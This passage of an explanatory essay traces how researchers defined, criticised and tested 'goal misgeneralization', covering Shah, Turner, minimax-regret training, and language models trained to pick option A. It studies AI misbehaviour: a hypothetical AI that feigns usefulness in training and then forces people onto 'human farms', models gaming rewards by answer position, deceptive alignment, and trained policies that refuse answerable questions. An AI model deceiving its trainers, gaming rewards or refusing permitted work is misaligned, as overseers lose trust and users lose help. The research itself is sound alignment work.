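*Goal Misgeneralization* also linked its contrast between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization to older terms. It used an earlier distinction between ideal objectives (what designers want), design objectives (what they implement) and revealed objectives (what the system does). Specification gaming, or outer misalignment, is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. Three months later, in January 2023, Shah argued that this way of classifying failures often does not work.

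Shah had told two stories to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In both, an AI writes changes to software, and human programmers correctly judge whether each change is useful before merging it. After deployment, the AI forces people on "human farms" to spend their days merging worthless changes. The second story adds that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes only to win people's trust. Most of the researchers called the first story outer misalignment, while almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second story only adds information to the first, so it cannot clearly belong to a different category.

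Distinguishing the three objectives does not settle whether the failure is inner or outer. It is inner if the design objective was "useful changes, as judged by a programmer", and outer if it was "changes that a programmer merges". The two objectives coincided throughout training, so classifying the failure requires deciding what reward people *would have* given on the farms. A commenter added that this hypothetical reward had no influence on the model, and Shah agreed that this was another reason to be skeptical.

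An alternative is to look only at the feedback actually given during training. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if it was good but the model generalized badly. This avoids the question about the farms, but the classification then depends on what counts as good feedback.

| | Plain story | Story with deception |
|---|---|---|
| Most researchers' answers | Outer | Inner |
| Good feedback rewards good actions | Inner | Inner |
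| Good feedback rewards good actions done for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

Ngo had suggested a third approach in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, asking whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were the primary cause. Shah thought this was better for intuitive purposes, but noted that many failures do not have a single root cause. InstructGPT may be an example. A later essay, *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, recommends first deciding which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. For example, we might expect a narrow AI to learn, without being told, not to kidnap people, but want to specify this for a more general AI.

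Shah still considered CoinRun a clear case of goal misgeneralization, and the boat race in CoastRunners a clear case of specification gaming. Both are games in which a program calculates the reward, so everyone agrees on what the reward would be in a new situation. For most other systems, he preferred to discuss the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data rather than force each failure into one of the two categories.

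Alex Turner had made a more fundamental criticism a little earlier, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He objected to a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what they want, train an AI on it and then make sure that the AI cares only about that objective. He thought that writing such an objective and making the AI care only about it were both harder than necessary. An AI that cares about high scores from a diamond-grader, unlike one that cares about diamonds, has a reason to look for mistakes in the grader.

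Turner compared a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat whenever it lifts its front paws, even though lifting them is only a step toward the behavior the trainer wants. Turner also argued that human values arose this way. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximizing the signals from his brain's reward system, even though that system helped form his loyalty.

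If Turner is right, a gap between a system's reward and its goal is not a fault in itself. The DeepMind definition, however, uses the training score as its standard for the intended goal. A dog that was first given treats for lifting its paws, and now keeps them on the ground until told to stand, does badly by the standard of those treats, even though its owner would be delighted. The definition works for CoinRun, where the reward matches what the designers want, but it is awkward when developers use rewards mainly to teach.

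The case for abandoning the plan is weaker. Turner offered no worked-out method for giving an AI the right values by this route, and conceded that he had not yet described motivations he thought would lead to good outcomes. A commenter objected that an agent trained to value diamonds would keep meeting new situations in which the reward had to stay accurate, for example if the agent hid a diamond from the grader. Turner questioned this, but argued that even if it were true, accuracy in the situations an agent actually meets would be a far weaker requirement than accuracy in every situation it could imagine. He thought the main difficulty in alignment was predicting and controlling how an AI generalizes from its training, and the DeepMind examples illustrate the same difficulty.

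## How later research took up, absorbed or passed over the term

After 2022, some researchers built new theory and experiments on goal misgeneralization. Others treated it as one of many effects of distribution shift, or studied similar failures without using the term. Work that used the term did not always distinguish wrong goals from lost competence, and some work that didn't use it made that distinction carefully.

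### Why better predictions can make things worse

Christiano and Mikulik had argued that competent failures do more harm than incompetent ones. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) added that some of the usual ways of improving generalization can make competent failures worse. They call incompetent failures *capability misgeneralization*.

Their argument concerns an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates the reward in each state. PlaNet, an existing agent of this kind, generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and refines its plan accordingly. An agent with a poor transition model misjudges where its plans will lead, while one with a systematically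 biased reward model may carry out its plans perfectly but reach the wrong outcome.

Suppose the delivery robot plans like this and its reward model values the lift. Let q be the probability that a plan works, and let s be the share of buildings where the lift and the mail room are apart. As before, rescuing a stalled robot costs $5, and a parcel left at the wrong place costs $100. The average cost per trip, in dollars, is

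5(1 − q) + 100qs.

A better transition model raises q, which makes stalling rarer and wrong deliveries more common. If s is 20%, raising q from 0.6 to 0.95 increases the average cost from $14 to $19.25. If s is 2%, the same improvement reduces the average cost from $3.20 to $2.15. The break-even value of s is 5%, which is the cost of a stall divided by the cost of a wrong delivery. A robot with the right reward model would always benefit from the improvement.

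The argument is sound for an agent with two separate models, but the separation is rarely complete. PlaNet's reward and transition models share an internal representation of the state, so a better representation might correct some errors in both. Many other agents, including the one in CoinRun, have no explicit transition model. Ngo and colleagues extend the argument to any policy that consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes the policy favors, but they consider it an open question how far ordinary networks do this. Their definition is close to the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, so the argument is strongest for the kind of system Shah had wanted to leave out of the discussion.

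### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The CoinRun experiments had shown that moving the coin in a few training levels could correct the agent's goal, but someone had to know that the coin mattered. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues looked for a training method that would find such levels by itself in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

They begin with a true goal and a proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than C. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

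Standard reinforcement learning is meant to maximize the average return in training, but in practice it stops somewhat short of the best policy. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training could return a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there. Such a policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if one level in a thousand is distinguishing and training gets within 0.01 of the best return, it may never correct a mouse that ignores the cheese. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome, because it doesn't account for the network's inductive biases.

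The alternative is to minimize *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return that the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Here θ is the level and V is the expected return on the true goal. An adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best possible result in this contest is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the proxy. The proof is short in the simplest case, where the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels.

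This guarantee covers failures from incompetence as well as from wrong goals, because a mouse that gets lost also has high regret. Regret-based training treats both kinds of failure alike, and other researchers had already promoted it as a way to make agents' capabilities more robust. The idea of a proxy goal gave Abdel Sadek and colleagues a new reason to use it.

They tested it in three grid-world games: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. With standard training on a fixed mixture of levels, the agents pursued the proxy in the corner maze and the keys game unless at least about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this.

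The regret-based methods needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels. One, a form of prioritized level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those levels. In the corner maze, every version of both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The most powerful version, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, performed well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

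Developers would not normally know the best possible return. A more practical way to estimate regret uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level instead. In the keys game, this made ACCEL perform worse than standard training. The distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck, and its estimated regret stays low on the levels where it is failing. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could succeed only if its random changes could create some.

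With regret-based training, developers therefore do not have to identify the proxy themselves. They still need a simulator that can produce the situations that reveal it, and a reward that is correct in those situations. Developers can easily provide both for a maze, but they would have neither for the assistant whose training had not included a pandemic.

### Language models that learned to choose option A

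In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) deliberately built an ambiguity like CoinRun's into the training of language models. They turned math word problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them, always with the correct answer at option A. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

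Many of the models learned to choose A. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. When the researchers shuffled the answers in training, the same model chose A 33% of the time and got about 67% right. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly still solved the problems, but size alone did not determine which models were susceptible.

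The models retained at least some of their arithmetic ability. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters often worked out the correct number and then chose the wrong option, usually A. A second language model, used as a judge, found this pattern in 66% of Qwen2.5's answers, compared with 6% after training on shuffled answers. A simpler check that looked only for the correct final number found it in 19%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both checks show a large increase.

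The habit also spread to other subjects. On a small set of questions about biology, logic and other topics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. Mishra and colleagues also gave it a single question with one honest and one harmful option. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A and never when it was B, so it was choosing by position rather than preferring harm. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, some models recovered, but two of the three runs of this model still chose A on about 84% of the questions in other subjects.

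Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and the correct reasoning is good evidence that the models kept their competence. However, the CoinRun agent uses its skill at jumping to reach the wall, whereas a model can choose A without doing any arithmetic. Under the formal definition of Langosco and colleagues, a system that always gives the same output looks more like a device than an agent. "Choose A" also hardly counts as the non-trivial task that the DeepMind team required. The design may also have encouraged the habit, because the first stage of training rewarded single letters and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering only in the last stage.

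### Which goal an agent will learn

Experiments like these usually test one proxy that researchers chose in advance. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict how agents would choose among many possible goals. They treat goal misgeneralization as one case of *goal generalisation*, a neutral term that avoids the dispute over the prefix "mis-".

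The researchers trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Recording the "neither" cases let them distinguish agents that failed to reach any object from agents that went to an unexpected one.

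To find out whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

For example, if an agent prefers a red cross to a black ring 73% of the time, and the ring to a blue diamond 73% of the time, the model predicts that it will prefer the cross to the diamond 88% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs held back from the calculation. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together.

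The agents often kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second object. Shape generally mattered more than color, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines had mostly followed color. The proxy an agent learns evidently depends on details of the objects and the training, so a result from one maze is a poor guide to another. Brown and Young's more useful contribution is a simple model of how preferences change during training. It predicted the choices of agents whose training histories had not been used to fit it.

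*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the distinction in another way, by assuming competence and studying only the goal. It defines an agent as *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal under every possible shift, which excludes capability failures. In its main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind, but its developers have no measurements of sunshine. The AI might learn to give its own best guess about sunshine, or to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept. As with other goals that match in training, feedback on the AI's behavior cannot guarantee that it will learn the honest goal, even if the evaluators make no mistakes.

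The term also appears in research with other aims. Marton's doctoral thesis on decision trees, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization. Decision trees suit this purpose because a person can read a policy written as a tree as a series of if-then rules.

### Back into distribution shift

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, worked in the opposite direction, matching established safety problems to particular types of shift. They describe goal misgeneralization as one of many forms of misalignment and attribute it to distribution shift. To explain the connection, they define *environmental change*, in which an input has two kinds of features. A content feature C has the same relationship to the correct answer Y in every environment, while a spurious feature Z does not:

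P(Y | C, E = e₁) = P(Y | C, E = e₂) for every pair of environments, but

P(Y | Z, E = e₁) ≠ P(Y | Z, E = e₂) for at least one pair.

In their example, a classifier learns to recognize waterbirds by the water behind them. If the base objective is to predict the bird from the whole picture and the mesa-objective is to predict it from the background, then misclassifying a waterbird photographed over land is a failure of inner alignment.

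This turns the objection of 2020 into a research program. Hubinger and colleagues had reserved "mesa-objective" for systems that search, and a bird classifier does not search, so Liu and colleagues use the word more broadly. Their mapping also does not distinguish wrong goals from lost competence. Suppose one delivery robot heads for the lift and another navigates by a pattern of floor tiles that happened to be the same in every training building. In a new building, the first delivers the parcel to the wrong place and the second gets lost. The mapping classifies these failures together because both robots relied on a spurious feature.

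In return, Liu and colleagues can draw on many existing methods. One family, *invariant learning*, looks for features whose relationship to the answer is the same in all the training environments. In the delivery company's forty buildings, the lift passes this test because its relationship to the right destination never varies. If the lift and the mail room were apart in five of those buildings, the lift would fail the test, and invariant learning could help. Liu and colleagues also hope to apply such methods to deceptive alignment. That looks harder, since a deceptive system would behave well in every training environment.

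Some safety researchers describe misalignment in general as misgeneralization. They consider a system aligned in any situation where it behaves well, and ask whether that behavior carries over to other situations. Even deception counts as misgeneralization, because a deceptive system's good behavior does not carry over to situations without supervision. This approach avoids inferring a hidden goal from behavior, which Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be impossible without further assumptions. It also suggests the same response to either kind of failure: an agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help or do something safe. Like the similar proposals of 2016, this works only if the agent notices that the situation is unfamiliar, which is difficult in CoinRun when only the coin has moved.

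Supporters of this view still see a real difference between a system that tries to be safe and fails and one that does not try. They use the behavioral description alongside talk of goals because people can test it directly. But the description does not show a developer choosing a remedy which part of the system is at fault, and Ngo and colleagues' planning argument depended on that information.

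A milder form of absorption keeps the term's definition but groups it with other phenomena. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the heading "unintended misgeneralization" for goal misgeneralization in the usual sense, the weakening of a language model's safety training after fine-tuning on harmless data, and *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a language model misbehave much more widely. The shared heading makes it easy to miss that some emergent misalignment experiments use training data containing harmful advice, whereas every reward in CoinRun was correct.

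### Similar failures without the term

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, cite the CoinRun paper but do not adopt its term, "goal misgeneralization". They still distinguish capability failures from cases where a model behaves capably in ways its developers did not intend, and they designed an experiment to show the second without the first.

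They fine-tuned a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses the same questions when they are labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time and got about 40% of the questions right under either label. The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A. Accuracy rose to 63% on those questions and fell to zero on the same questions labeled B.

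A simple mathematical model explains the result. Suppose the language model is a mixture of fixed policies, each with a weight wᵢ that depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ. If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i in training and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture, the scores change at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5, and Alice earns 0.8 on label A while Bob earns nothing. The weighted average R̄ is then 0.4, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.2 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Training makes Alice more common without changing how she behaves, so her refusals on label B also become more common.

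The model can still answer the questions, so it has not lost the capability. But refusing to answer takes no skill, so this is not a clear case of competently pursuing another goal either. The two-way division has no obvious place for a system that keeps an ability but does not use it. A variation comes closer to goal misgeneralization, because the unhelpful character chooses the letter after the correct one, which it can do reliably only by knowing the correct answer. In this version, training on label A reduced accuracy on label B from 40% to 15%.

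Another experiment bears on Shah's hope that regular retraining would keep a system's behavior acceptable as the world changes. Barzdukas and colleagues labeled questions with years and taught a model three policies, which stopped answering after 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 improved the model's answers for each of those years, but the model still refused every question from 2027. None of the three policies answered questions from 2027, so selecting among them could not have produced one that did. In all these experiments the researchers taught the model its bad behavior first, so the results show what reinforcement learning can select. As Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge, the results are no evidence that models acquire such policies on their own.

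*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by their causes. It divides one step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five components: the starting state, what the agent observes, how it carries out its policy, how the environment responds, and the reward. A shift occurs when at least one of these changes between training and deployment or while the agent is operating. By this scheme, moving the coin in CoinRun changes the starting state, while altering the picture's contrast changes what the agent observes.

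Those two changes happened to produce a goal failure and a capability failure, but the same kind of change does not always produce the same kind of failure. Moving the mail room also changes the starting state, and one robot may respond by going to the lift while another gets lost. Wibowo and colleagues measure how far performance drops and how quickly and completely it recovers. The drop would be the same for both robots, but recovery might differ, as it might with fine-tuning, so their measurements could capture part of the distinction without referring to goals. Their main warning, that an agent able to withstand one kind of shift may not withstand another, also applies to goal misgeneralization.

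### Short definitions and their side effects

Reports for a wider readership kept the term but simplified its meaning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as a system correctly following an objective in training but applying it "in unintended ways" in a different environment. This suggests that the system had the right objective and misapplied it, but the CoinRun agent may never have had the coin as its objective. The definition also does not mention competence, so it could also cover a robot that gets stuck because it follows its usual route in a new building. The 2026 edition cites the papers by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, along with the work on minimax regret.

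*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a proposal for AI systems that do not act as agents, presents goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as the two general ways in which training by reward could produce misaligned agents. It notes that both can happen at once and that either alone would be enough to produce misalignment. It attributes goal misgeneralization to "training on a limited amount of data". This is only loosely true, because more CoinRun levels of the same kind would not have helped.

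*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) used the term but questioned the evidence for goal misgeneralization. It accepted that the problem had occurred when test data were very different from training data, but found no evidence of it in more realistic settings. It added that nobody could yet show conclusively that the systems in these examples had learned a goal at all, though it considered the reply that this may not matter if a capable system behaves as though it had. It also argued that systems with badly misgeneralized goals might lose capabilities too, which would make developers unlikely to deploy them.

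The last point is weak for systems like the CoinRun agent, which had excellent test scores until researchers moved the coin, and which kept its skills afterward. The doubt about realism has held up better, because researchers deliberately created the ambiguity in the newer experiments with mazes, option A, and Alice and Bob.
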